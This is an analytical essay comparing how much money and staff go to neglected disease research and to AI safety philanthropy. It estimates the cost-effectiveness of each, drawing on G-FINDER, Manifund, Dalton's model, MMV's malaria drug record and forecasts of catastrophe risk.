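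The total damage is hard to estimate. The Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Innovation Interrupted* maps a selection of projects that the US changes disrupted, but does not add up the money they lost. Some diseases depend heavily on NIH funding. The NIH supplied 27% of malaria research money in 2024, ahead of industry at 25% and the Gates Foundation at 24%, according to The Star's *Top funders for malaria related research and development globally* (2025). Some of this money is less exposed to a retreat from foreign spending, because most of what rich countries spend on global health R&D stays at home, as the title of Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* indicates.

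*Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the funding that product development partnerships receive for neglected disease research fell for five years in a row, to a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation, their largest backer, cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024, and DNDi cut its research spending by 23% in 2025. The UK, their largest government funder, raised its contribution from $40 million to about $62 million in 2024, but is reducing its overall aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Germany also plans to cut global health funding. At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, a senior official in its research ministry called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned them that funders could no longer promise to keep every good one alive.

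Swissinfo reports that DNDi, Medicines for Malaria Venture and a third Geneva partnership, which develops antibiotics, have multi-year grants that secure their financing for the next five years. In June 2026 they formed an alliance to share research staff, advocacy and other costs.

The cuts make the field more neglected, but not by much in percentage terms. If total spending falls by 10%, an extra dollar becomes an 11% larger share of the budget. A 23% fall across the whole field, as deep as DNDi's, would make that share 30% larger. Replacement money could be worth far more than these percentages imply for a trial that loses its funding halfway through.

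### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund lists 13 grantmakers. In the table below, a dash means Manifund gives no figure, and the last row combines BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected for 2026 ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
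| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | — | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

If the 2026 figures are right, AI safety philanthropy more than tripled in a year. But the largest of them, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, is its allocation for all catastrophic risks, including those that do not come from AI. Its 2025 figure of $409 million probably also includes some grants for other risks, because it combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a general fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient has separately said that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2025. That is more than its public database shows for the whole AI fund, so the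 database is missing some AI grants.

Several other 2026 entries are plans or estimates:

- Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, gave its $200 million target on a hiring page that it has since removed.
- Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it funds, including animal welfare.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". That programme also covers biological defence and the effects of AI on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants, and the $250 million is Manifund's estimate.

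A stricter count for 2026 includes only what funders had recorded, announced or nearly settled by early November. Coefficient's database showed $287 million, and Manifund names three grants missing from the database, worth about $240 million. The OpenAI Foundation's pending grants add $130 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations $63 million, Astralis $60 million and Lightcone Commons $45 million. BlueDot and Manifund add $16 million. The total is about $840 million, less than half the headline sum but well above the 2025 figure. The count excludes Longview and Macroscopic, and one of the Coefficient grants runs over two years.

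Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot, a training organisation that now also makes grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund does not expect such overlaps to change the overall picture much.

AI safety depends heavily on a few donors, as disease philanthropy depends on the Gates Foundation. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 sum, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations and helps fund Lightcone Commons. A change in the couple's giving would therefore affect several rows of the table.

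The table leaves out most government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Manifund mentions a few such items. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a research fund of over £27 million with money from companies and philanthropists. Two US federal agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on making AI systems understandable and controllable.

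AI companies' spending on safety would be hard to count even with full access to their accounts. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. Counting all such work could make the safety budget many times larger than counting only research aimed at preventing catastrophe.

### How many people work in each field

Someone choosing a career needs to know how many people a field has, because one more researcher adds 0.05% to a workforce of 2,000 but only 0.005% to a workforce of 20,000. G-FINDER tracks money and does not count scientists. Manifund counts funders' staff, about 140 full-time equivalents across its table, with more than half at Coefficient. These people choose and manage grants, and most do no research.

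Salaries give a rough upper limit on the number of people that philanthropy can support. The organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, and Schmidt Sciences offers AI fellowships at $160,000. At $250,000 per person, the $566 million given in 2025 could have supported at most about 2,300 people for a year. The true number would be lower, because grants also pay for computing, offices and events, and some of the money is for later years. This estimate excludes safety staff at AI companies.

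At the same cost per person, $4.17 billion would pay for about 16,700 people. This conversion is even less reliable for disease research, because clinical trials use much of the budget and salaries are lower in many of the countries where the trials are run. The result is perhaps seven times the philanthropically funded AI safety workforce in 2025, but only because the budget was seven times as large.

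The AI safety workforce is also changing quickly. In May 2026, BlueDot began offering grants to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and by November it had made 95, averaging about $59,000. A student who starts a doctorate now may therefore graduate into a much larger field.

### Comparing like with like

The $4.17 billion for disease research includes money from governments and companies, which the figures for AI safety philanthropy mostly leave out. Philanthropy alone gave neglected disease research $929 million in 2023 and AI safety $566 million in 2025, so disease research received 1.6 times as much. The $1,852 million expected for AI safety in 2026 would be twice the disease figure. On the stricter count of $840 million, the two fields are about level. The disease figures in these comparisons are at least two years older than the AI safety figures, and disease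 philanthropy may not have stayed at $929 million, because the Gates Foundation later made cuts to the partnerships.

Comparing the two fields' full totals requires a figure for AI safety spending by companies and governments. If philanthropy reaches $1.85 billion in 2026 and disease research stays near $4.1 billion, companies and governments would have to spend about $2.2 billion on AI safety for the totals to be equal, or about $3.3 billion on the stricter count. Whether they spend that much depends partly on how much of the work on ordinary products counts as AI safety.

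The two sources also record money at different stages. G-FINDER reports investments made in a given financial year, while Manifund's figures mix payments, commitments and plans. The amounts announced and paid can differ greatly. Manifund cites a report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026 but had paid out just under $200 million.

The two fields differ more in past spending than in current spending. Manifund's database lists $3.5 billion in AI safety grants since 2007. Spending on neglected disease research was about $43 billion in the ten years to 2023 alone. Disease research has therefore had at least 12 times as much past spending, but its annual budget is only a little over twice as large if the 2026 AI forecasts are right. A donor who thinks AI safety will keep growing rapidly should give more weight to the comparison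 of annual budgets, for the reasons in Cotton-Barratt's model.

### Funding per year of healthy life lost

Some diseases cause more harm than others, so a small research budget does not by itself show that a disease gets less than its share. Dividing a year's research funding by the DALYs lost that year adjusts for this. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year and receives about $700 million in research funding. If each death means 60 lost years of healthy life, the total is 36 million DALYs, or roughly $19 of research per DALY. Including non-fatal illness would lower this figure, and accounting for older victims, who lose fewer years, would raise it.

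According to the GHIT Fund, trachoma has left 1.9 million people blind or with impaired sight. If their average disability weight is 0.1, they lose 190,000 DALYs a year. Research funding per DALY was $0 in 2023, but it would rise to about $15, not far below malaria, if the makers of the new test spent their $2.9 million within one year. Because there are so few grants, an average over several years is more informative than any single year.

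The ratio can also mislead when a disease has become much rarer. Sleeping sickness cases have fallen by 98% since 1999, according to allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action* (2026). If the harm fell in proportion and research spending stayed the same, funding per DALY would have risen fiftyfold. The disease would look generously funded only because earlier research and control programmes worked. For HIV, the ratio makes funding look too low if it uses the worldwide burden, because G-FINDER leaves out most HIV drug research.

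AI safety has no equivalent ratio, because there is no annual loss to divide by.

### How the boundary changes the answer

Either cause can look more neglected, depending on how broadly one defines the disease field. The table compares AI safety philanthropy with the disease field under several definitions.

| What counts as the disease field | Yearly funding | Compared with AI safety in 2025 | Compared with AI safety expected for 2026 |
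| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All global health research, including COVID-19 (2024) | just over $8 billion | 14 times as much | 4.3 times as much |
| All neglected disease research (2023) | $4,170 million | 7.4 times as much | 2.3 times as much |
| HIV research (2023) | $1,269 million | 2.2 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| Philanthropy for neglected disease research (2023) | $929 million | 1.6 times as much | 0.5 times as much |
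| Tuberculosis research (2023) | $806 million | 1.4 times as much | 0.4 times as much |
| Research on neglected tropical diseases only (2020) | $328 million | 0.6 times as much | 0.2 times as much |
| Mycetoma research (2023) | under $2.5 million | less than 1/200 | less than 1/700 |

The figure for neglected tropical diseases comes from DNDi and is several years old. It leaves out HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which get most of the money. Counting company and government spending on AI safety would lower every ratio in the table.

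AI safety can be divided just as finely. In 2026 several funders, including Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind, together offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting AI systems. Another fund supports work on corrigibility, which means designing AI systems that accept correction from people. It awarded $132,000 in its first round and has paid another $75,000 in prizes. Other grants also support corrigibility, so this is not the topic's whole budget. Still, comparing mycetoma with one such topic is fairer than comparing it with all of AI safety, and mycetoma then no longer looks hundreds of times more neglected.

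The right boundary for counting a field's money is the one the donor used to measure the problem's scale. By that measure, a mycetoma drug addresses a very neglected but fairly small problem. A donor who funds a method for testing many kinds of drug candidate might count the burden of several diseases, but must then also count the research money for all of them.

Even a careful definition of a field leaves out some useful work. DNDi found fexinidazole, a treatment for sleeping sickness, in the drug company Sanofi's compound library. Another company, which later merged with Sanofi, had first discovered the molecule in 1978. A count of spending on sleeping sickness since DNDi began its search would leave out the cost of that discovery. Similarly, some researchers study how neural networks work without aiming to prevent a catastrophe, and they may produce tools that safety researchers later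 use.

### Why spending on AI development is the wrong comparison

Advocates for AI safety often compare the field's budget with the far larger sums that companies spend on building AI, but this ratio can rise without AI safety becoming more neglected. Suppose that companies spend $500 billion a year on AI development and the world spends $2 billion on safety. If the companies double their spending, the ratio rises from 250:1 to 500:1, but an extra $1 million for safety still increases safety resources by 0.05%.

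Development spending also affects other parts of the estimate. Faster development may increase the scale of the problem by making a catastrophe more likely, and may leave less time to find a solution. It also gives safety researchers more capable models to study, which could make their work easier or harder. A donor should include these effects under scale and tractability, where each can be debated, because the ratio of the two budgets does not show how large they are.

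The ratio of AI safety spending to AI development spending has no equivalent in disease research. Nobody pays to spread malaria, so there is no opposing budget to compare with the roughly $700 million spent on malaria research. A donor who judged the neglect of AI safety by comparing its funding with that of AI development, but judged the neglect of malaria research by its funding alone, would be using two different definitions of neglect.

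## What extra money for neglected disease research achieves

Besides a field's budget, Cotton-Barratt's formula for the value of an extra dollar needs the harm a disease does each year and a rough idea of how hard the problem is. Max Dalton estimated these for neglected diseases in 2014, during a research internship with Cotton-Barratt. A year later, Giving What We Can reviewed the literature and found no other cost-effectiveness study that estimated the value of an extra dollar for future research.

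### Dalton's estimate

Dalton took the burden of each disease from the Global Burden of Disease study of 2010 and research spending from G-FINDER. Several WHO figures fell outside the burden study's 95% ranges, so he treated those ranges as 90% ranges to allow for more error. G-FINDER misses some funders, so he added $1 million to each disease's budget and then raised the total by 6%. He also assumed that published costs of developing vaccines were a third too low, because many came from vaccines that had succeeded, which were probably easier to develop.

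As in Cotton-Barratt's formula, extra money brings a discovery forward. Dalton assumed that the disease then ends sooner by the same amount. Each year gained is worth one year of the disease's current burden. Dalton left out the cost of distributing the new product because somebody would have to pay it anyway, and the donor only makes that payment happen earlier.

Dalton also needed to know how much more research a bigger budget buys. Economists call this the elasticity of research to funding, and he set it at 0.35, so that 10% more money buys about 3.5% more research. He had almost no data. He reasoned that doubling everything research needs, including trained scientists, would double the output, so doubling the money alone would do less. He also expected diminishing returns to research, but this may count the same effect twice, because Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve already includes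 them. An elasticity of 0.7 would double every result in the table.

| Research area | DALYs averted per $1,000 (median) | Rough 95% interval | Cost per DALY at the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 121 | 12 to 1,216 | $8 |
| Salmonella infections | 74 | 1.3 to 4,179 | $14 |
| Ascariasis (roundworm) | 63 | 6 to 703 | $16 |
| Hookworm | 52 | 5 to 552 | $19 |
| Trichuriasis (whipworm) | 49 | 4 to 638 | $20 |
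| All neglected diseases | 13.9 | 1.43 to 130 | $72 |
| Leprosy | 0.058 | not stated | $17,000 |

The top charities of the time averted about 20 DALYs per $1,000. Dalton's median for the whole field is lower, but his interval runs from a fourteenth of the charities' figure to more than six times that figure. Today's benchmark of $5,000 per life is equivalent to about 12 DALYs per $1,000, which would put Dalton's median slightly above it, though his data on disease burdens and research budgets are more than a decade old.

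Published accounts of the study disagree about malaria. Dalton lists malaria among the diseases where research averts more than 20 DALYs per $1,000 (less than $50 per DALY), but Giving What We Can reports the study's malaria figure as $91 per DALY. Malaria research is therefore more cost-effective than the charities of 2014 by Dalton's account, but less cost-effective by Giving What We Can's.

Dalton left two benefits out of these headline figures because he thought them too uncertain or too indirect, though both would raise the estimates. Once a disease is gone, the money for research on it can go to other research. He estimated that each dollar given today would free about 47 cents this way, though the amount could be anywhere from 3 to 80 cents. The money for treating the disease also becomes available, which he valued at 5 to 17 DALYs per $1,000, depending on the disease.

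A more serious problem is that the model assumes research will end the disease. Some diseases may never be eradicated, especially those that also infect animals, and others may disappear without a new product. Dalton's example was schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm infection that a very cheap drug can treat. Suppose the drug could eliminate the disease ten years before a vaccine was ready. Getting the vaccine two years sooner would then help almost nobody, but the model would still count two full years of the disease's burden as a benefit of the research. For this reason, Giving What We Can concluded that the study probably overestimated the value of research.

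Dalton spent about two weeks on the work and Cotton-Barratt half a week. Dalton thought the results justified closer study but not an immediate change in what donors fund.

### Why leprosy research scores so low

Diarrhoeal disease research scored about 2,000 times higher than leprosy research. Dalton attributes most of this gap to the disease burden, which was 89 million DALYs a year for diarrhoeal diseases and 5,500 for leprosy. The formula divides the burden by the research budget, so a small budget offsets a small burden only if it is proportionally small. Diarrhoeal research received $127 million a year, or $1.43 for each DALY lost. Leprosy research would have matched that ratio only if the world had spent less than $8,000 a year on it.

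Developing a product costs no less when the disease burden is small. *Accelerating vaccine research and development for skin neglected tropical diseases*, which makes the case for vaccines against leprosy and two other diseases, puts the cost of a vaccine at hundreds of millions of dollars over 12 to 15 years, with a significant risk of failure. If $200 million were certain to produce a vaccine that ended leprosy 20 years early, it would avert 110,000 DALYs on Dalton's burden figure, at about $1,800 each. The same article argues that burden figures miss lost income and stigma, and both are serious for people with leprosy. But this uncounted harm would have to be about 20 times the counted harm for the vaccine to be as cost-effective as bed nets.

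### The calculation for malaria with current figures

The steps below are the author's own arithmetic, which applies Dalton's method to recent figures for malaria.

1. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO figures cited by LSE, the London School of Economics. At 60 lost years of healthy life per death, the burden is 36.6 million DALYs a year.
2. Malaria research received about $700 million in 2023. Dalton's corrections for missing funders raise this to $743 million.
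3. An extra $1,000 is 1.35 millionths of that budget, which would bring discoveries forward by about 42 seconds if research grew in proportion to money. With an elasticity of 0.35, the gain is about 15 seconds.
4. Fifteen seconds of the malaria burden is 17.2 DALYs.
5. Research may fail, and much of the work may still lie ahead. For diarrhoeal diseases, dividing Dalton's published result by the burden, budget and elasticity leaves a factor of about 0.53 for the chance of success and the remaining difficulty. If malaria is similar, the result is 17.2 × 0.53 = 9.1 DALYs per $1,000, or about $110 per DALY.

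This estimate is somewhat worse than the benchmark of $83, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty. If the error is a factor of ten either way, as it was for most of Dalton's diseases, the range is $11 to $1,100 per DALY. Without the elasticity, the central figure would be $38, so a donor who thinks malaria research lacks only money would choose research over nets.

The factor of 0.53 is optimistic. It would be correct if success were certain by the time total spending reached 6.6 times past spending. With Cotton-Barratt's assumptions for nuclear fusion (a 50% chance of success by 100 times past spending), the factor is 0.11 and the cost rises to about $530 per DALY.

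The burden could also grow if nobody did the research. Malaria parasites are becoming resistant to current drugs, and mosquitoes to insecticides. Giving What We Can points out that some research is needed just to maintain the protection people already have. A model that holds the burden constant leaves out this benefit.

### What new products cost

Another way to value research is to look at the products in development. Young and colleagues listed 538 candidates in August 2017 and estimated that taking them all through trials would cost $16.3 billion over 10 to 12 years. They expected about 128 to reach the market, including 73 diagnostic tests but no highly effective vaccine against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria. Adding these three vaccines and 15 other missing products would cost another $13.6 billion to $21.8 billion.

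Most of the spending would come early, so the field would need $4.5 billion to $5.8 billion a year for the first five years. It was spending about $3 billion a year on product development, leaving a gap of at least $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year. The effect of extra money depends heavily on the product. An extra $10 million would pay for nearly one new diagnostic test, at $10.6 million per expected launch, or for about 0.2% of the cost of a malaria vaccine.

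Developing a new vaccine for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria is so expensive because the cost includes the candidates that fail. The table shows the calculation for one successful vaccine, using the study's assumptions.

| Stage | Candidates entering | Cost of each | Total | Share that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 244 | $16.6 million | $4,050 million | 41% |
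| Phase I | 100 | $2.5 million | $250 million | 50% |
| Phase II | 50 | $13.9 million | $695 million | 5% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | $223 million | $558 million | 40% |

The total cost is $5.55 billion, including about $256 million for the successful vaccine's own tests and trials. Small errors in the pass rates compound from stage to stage. When Young and colleagues lowered every pass rate in their whole model by 10%, the expected number of launches fell by 30%, from 128 to 89.

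A later count covers a wider set of conditions, including emerging infections and maternal health. *Health and economic benefits of improving efficiencies in product development* (Ogbuoji, Schäferhoff and colleagues, 2024) found 1,498 candidates and projected 453 launches between 2023 and 2044, according to *Global health 2050*.

### From products to health

A year earlier, several of the same Duke University researchers had estimated how new products would affect health. In *Investing in a global pooled-funding mechanism for late-stage clinical trials*, Zimmerman, Diab and colleagues (2023) considered a hypothetical international fund that would pay for phase III trials. They simulated the progress of the 2019 pipeline 100 times and counted the health benefits up to 2035. They assumed that a new vaccine would cut cases by 10% in its first year on the market and by another 10% each year after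 that, up to 90%, and that new drugs and tests would extend treatment to more patients at the same pace.

| What the fund would support | DALYs averted | Average cost per DALY | Cost of each additional DALY over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines for 4 diseases | 516 million | $84 | — |
| Vaccines and drugs for 9 diseases | 674 million | $75 | $49 |
| Vaccines, drugs and tests for 30 diseases | 1 billion | $114 | $186 |

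The average for the widest portfolio, $114 per DALY, is close to the recalculated figure for malaria, but the two figures measure different benefits. The Duke group compared each new product with a world that did not have it by 2035 and so credited it with all its health benefits, whereas Dalton counted only the benefits of getting a product sooner.

They also counted different costs. Averting a billion DALYs at $114 each costs $114 billion, far more than any plausible bill for phase III trials, so most of the money must be for buying vaccines, priced at $10 a dose. The total excludes earlier research. If a donor paid for a trial and governments bought the vaccine, the donor's cost per DALY would seem much lower, but the governments could have spent their money on something else.

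### The estimate of $405 per dollar

*The Impact of Global Health R&D* (2024), by Policy Cures Research (now Impact Global Health), estimates that every dollar spent on neglected disease research returns $405 to society. It compares $123 billion of research spending, starting in 1994, with 40.7 million lives saved and 2.83 billion DALYs averted between 2000 and 2040, and puts the net benefit at $49.7 trillion.

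The $405 return per dollar comes mostly from valuing each DALY at about $17,600. The research spending works out to about $43 per DALY averted, or $3,000 per life saved. If DALYs are valued the same way, bed nets that avert a DALY for $83 would return about $210 per dollar. So even if the estimate is right, research is about twice as cost-effective as delivering bed nets, and the $43 does not include the cost of getting the products to patients.

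Paul Barnsley, who leads the organisation's research and analysis, defended the figure in *The Impact of Global Health R&D* (2024), an interview with the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene. Giving less weight to lives saved in the future lowers the return to $266. Valuing people only by what they produce, an approach Barnsley rejects, lowers it to $65. Both tests change the value placed on a saved life, but a donor comparing research with bed nets needs to know how many lives the extra money saves.

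More than 70% of the estimated benefit was still to come when the study was published. That benefit depends on 182 products then still in development, and on health systems that can deliver them. Barnsley says his team was realistic about scientific failure but "fairly optimistic" that the candidates would get the funding they needed, some of which donors have since cut.

### Why past averages overstate the next dollar

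Studies that look back at a famous product, such as the polio vaccine, leave out failed attempts. If one candidate in 50 succeeds and all 50 cost the same, the return on the successful candidate is 50 times the return on all the money spent.

Policy Cures Research avoided this mistake by including spending on failed products, but an average over a whole field can still overstate what extra money achieves, because funders tend to support the best opportunities first. In the Duke group's table, the widest portfolio costs an average of $114 per DALY, but the final expansion costs $186 per DALY. Large drug companies spent $1.19 billion per new drug in 2010 and $2.17 billion in 2018, according to Deloitte figures cited in *Determining the societal value of a prospective drug for ME/CFS in Germany*. The increase may reflect a shortage of easy discoveries, though companies also changed which diseases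 they worked on.

Averages also tend to count the benefits of products that research would have produced anyway. Giving What We Can describes a 2005 Center for Global Development estimate of what it would cost to avert a DALY by promising to buy a malaria vaccine. The cost is $15 if nobody would ever have made the vaccine otherwise, $23 if the promise brings the vaccine forward by ten years, and $80 to $90 if it brings it forward by two.

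Extra research money can return more per dollar than the average. A study of HIV vaccine research for the Copenhagen Consensus Center estimated the average return at 3 to 48 times the cost, and the return on an extra $100 million a year at 4 to 106 times. The higher estimates depend on the assumption that the extra money would bring the vaccine forward by between five months and a year, so someone who doubts that speed-up has no reason to accept them.

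Giving What We Can argues that a small gift can be worthwhile in expectation even when a project costs hundreds of millions, though donors sometimes worry that such a gift has no effect. Its example is a programme that costs $800 million and averts 80 million DALYs. Most single dollars change nothing, but one completes the budget and makes the whole programme possible. If every dollar is equally likely to be that one, each averts a tenth of a DALY in expectation, or one DALY per $10. The value of a new donation therefore depends on the average cost per DALY of the next programme in line, which may be much higher than that of the field's past programmes.

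The review found estimates from $8 to $235 per DALY, mostly between $10 and $100. Its author was suspicious that very different methods agreed so closely, because some of the organisations that produced the estimates campaign for research funding and could have chosen assumptions that gave an attractive result. In Giving What We Can's *Should we give to SCI or fund research into schistosomiasis?* (2015), he guessed that the true figure was $50 to $300 per DALY and advised donors to keep funding treatment for now.

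### Malaria drugs from first funding to lives saved

Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), the partnership that develops malaria drugs, has one of the few records that run from the first grant to the effect on patients. *Measuring the impact of global research and development investment* (Christen, Audibert and colleagues, 2026) compares all the funding MMV received from 2000 to 2023 with the drugs that manufacturers sold. One author works at MMV, and another is paid by a British government department that funds MMV.

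MMV received about $30 million in 2000, and its total funding had reached $1.06 billion, in 2023 prices, by the end of 2011. The study counts no averted deaths before 2012, when there were 19,525. The yearly number rose to about 240,000 in 2021. By the end of 2023, total funding was $2.3 billion and the drugs had averted an estimated 1.6 million deaths and 87 million DALYs.

One of the drugs is injectable artesunate, for severe malaria. The usual alternative was quinine, given into a vein. The authors assume that 10% of children treated with quinine die and that artesunate lowers the risk by 24%, so it saves 24 of every 1,000 children treated. They also assume that 5% of the supply is wasted and that 68% of the rest is given correctly to the right patients. That leaves about 15 lives saved for every 1,000 courses sold for children.

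Excluding the cost of delivery, the $2.3 billion comes to $26 per DALY, or about $1,450 per death averted, which looks far better than bed nets. The yearly delivery costs add up to $18.8 billion; the $785 million given in the paper's summary is the average per year. Including delivery raises the cost to about $240 per DALY, but this overstates the cost the new drugs added, because clinics would have spent some of the money on older drugs anyway.

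Christen and colleagues also credit MMV with all the benefit, although some of its products, such as the one for the seasonal programme that GiveWell recommends, combine older medicines that others had paid to discover and test. On the other hand, they count nothing after 2023, although patients still use the drugs. They estimate a return of $13 per dollar, including delivery costs, with an interval of $12.92 to $13.06. This narrow interval reflects only uncertainty about treatment and delivery costs. A different assumption about how the value of a life varies with income lowers the return to $3.84.

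### Failed candidates and unused products

MMV helped with the clinical development of more than 45 products, of which 16 were available and 12 had sales by 2023. The $2.3 billion includes spending on products that failed or were still in trials, so MMV's result isn't inflated by counting only successful drugs. But MMV may itself be an unusually successful partnership, and a donor in 2000 could have chosen one that achieved less.

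In Cotton-Barratt's model, a failure still has some value because it rules out one approach and brings researchers closer to one that works. But this helps only if they publish the result and someone continues the search.

Even a successful trial may do little for patients. Developers worked for decades on the malaria vaccine Mosquirix (RTS,S), which European regulators gave a favourable verdict in 2015. It prevented only 27% to 45% of cases over 18 months, and protection then weakened. WHO's advisers asked for pilot programmes before a wider rollout. Christen and colleagues cite a projection that puts the vaccine's return for 2021 to 2030 between 0.42 and 2.30, so it might not pay back its cost. Research on all malaria vaccines received $2.58 billion between 2007 and 2022, according to ASTMH.

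Development of other products stops before they reach the market. Giving What We Can notes that Ebola vaccines were in late development before the epidemic that began in 2013, but nobody brought them to market because the disease caused so little harm at the time. Dalton's formula, which uses the current disease burden, would also have given them almost no value. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* reports that companies have abandoned other potentially effective medicines for economic reasons, and that oral eflornithine for sleeping sickness would be unavailable today without special campaigns in the 1990s.

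Once a product works, extra money may do the most good if it is spent on registration and supply. Christen and colleagues report that funders of product development partnerships give much less for this than for research, and that delays at this stage hold back the health benefits.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses health research

Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria* explains that the organization's science and global health fund often considers a problem neglected if public and private research spending on it is small relative to the DALYs it causes. This ratio is the inverse of the one in Dalton's formula, so it combines scale and neglectedness. Leprosy would not count as neglected on this measure because its budget, though small, is large relative to the DALYs it causes.

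Research spending per DALY can differ widely between diseases. *Global burden associated with 85 pathogens in 2019* cites a study of spending from 2000 to 2017 that found $9 per DALY for syphilis and $3,101 for genital herpes. The burden figures behind such ratios are uncertain. The same article estimates that syphilis caused 9.5 million DALYs in 2019, with a range of 3 million to 19 million.

Coefficient Giving is unlikely to fund most research on HIV, cancer, diabetes or other conditions that score less well on its criteria or fall outside its staff's expertise. Its grants cover various products and stages of development, including computational protein design, new tools for clean water and late-stage trials of malaria vaccines. A low ratio is not enough to win a grant, because the fund also considers whether the work is tractable. Staff usually approach researchers themselves, and the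 fund has historically supported only 1% to 2% of unsolicited proposals.

Such selection could matter more than the field's average. Giving What We Can thought that individual projects might be tens or hundreds of times better or worse than the average, but finding the good ones also costs money. In its example, a donor spends $200,000 on the search and finds a $1 million project that averts DALYs at $49 each, or $59 including the search. For a funder with $10 million to give and a search cost of $80,000, the search would add less than 1% to the cost per DALY, which gives large foundations with scientific staff an advantage over individual donors.

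## What extra money for AI safety achieves

A donor can value malaria research from counted deaths and the records of past drugs. AI safety has neither, so the published estimates multiply a chain of four numbers:

lives saved by an extra dollar = P × S × d × N

P is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, S is the share of that chance that safety work could remove, d is the part of S that the next dollar accounts for, and N is the number of people who would die. Nobody has observed P, S or d. N is about 8 billion if only people now alive count. Including future generations makes N far larger, so counting only present people is the less favorable assumption for AI safety.

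### The break-even point

Cutting the chance of everyone's death by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives. Saving that many with bed nets, at $5,000 per life, would cost $40 million. To match bed nets, a donor giving $1 billion to AI safety would need to lower the risk by 25 in a million, or 0.0025 percentage points.

This threshold is slightly too low because it counts lives and ignores age. A young child saved from malaria gains about 60 years of healthy life, while the average person now alive may have about 40 years left. Counting years raises the threshold by half, to 0.00375 points. It rises further if the catastrophe is decades away. One reader of Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) points out that people alive today will grow old and die, so a catastrophe late in the century would take few years of life from them.

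AI could also change what the same money achieves against malaria. A comment on SoGive's *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, a set of benchmarks for donors, notes that a child saved today gains 5 years of life instead of 40 if extinction comes in 5 years. A 5% chance of this lowers the expected value of bed nets by about 4%. A good outcome from AI could lower their value more, since AI might soon help to end malaria anyway.

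Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, launched a fund in May 2026 that divides donations among them. It cut the estimated value of work outside AI by 40% to allow for the effects of AI. A cut of that size would raise the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to about $8,300. Its head chose the figure by judgement, after informally asking several people. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model now has a separate multiplier for each fund, which can exceed 1 if AI would make the work more effective.

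Donors have suggested very different prices for reducing the risk of extinction. The SoGive comment includes a guess that $1 million spent on slowing AI down could cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Lifland used a range of $100 million to $1 billion for the same cut. Open Philanthropy once considered a deliberately cautious floor of $20 billion.

| Origin of the figure | Cost of a cut of 0.01 percentage points | Cost per present life saved |
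| --- | --- | --- |
| SoGive comment | $1 million | $1.25 |
| Lifland's range | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 |
| Break-even with bed nets | $4 billion | $5,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's floor | $20 billion | $25,000 |

None of these cost estimates comes from measured results. Another reader of Lifland's post traced his range to a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay. A funder's willingness to pay $100 million for a given cut in risk doesn't show that the money would achieve it. At the $20 billion floor, AI safety spending is five times less cost-effective than bed nets if only present people count, though one donor who cited that figure said it easily beat GiveWell's charities.

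### How likely a catastrophe is

The lowest widely used estimates of AI risk come from a 2022 forecasting tournament. More than 200 people took part over four months, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

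Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean was about 9%. The respondents know the technology, but most have no record as forecasters, and the question covered other extremely bad outcomes as well as extinction.

| Group | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to break even |
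| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 0.38% | 0.66% |
| Experts in the same tournament (2022) | 3% | 0.08% |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 0.05% |
| AI researchers, mean | about 9% | 0.03% |

If only people alive today count, the date of the risk matters as much as its total size. Of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk, only 0.03 percentage points fall before 2050. A donor who accepts that figure and cares only about deaths before 2050 would need $1 billion to remove 8% of the risk. The experts put the risk by 2050 at 1.1%, which lowers the required reduction to 0.23%.

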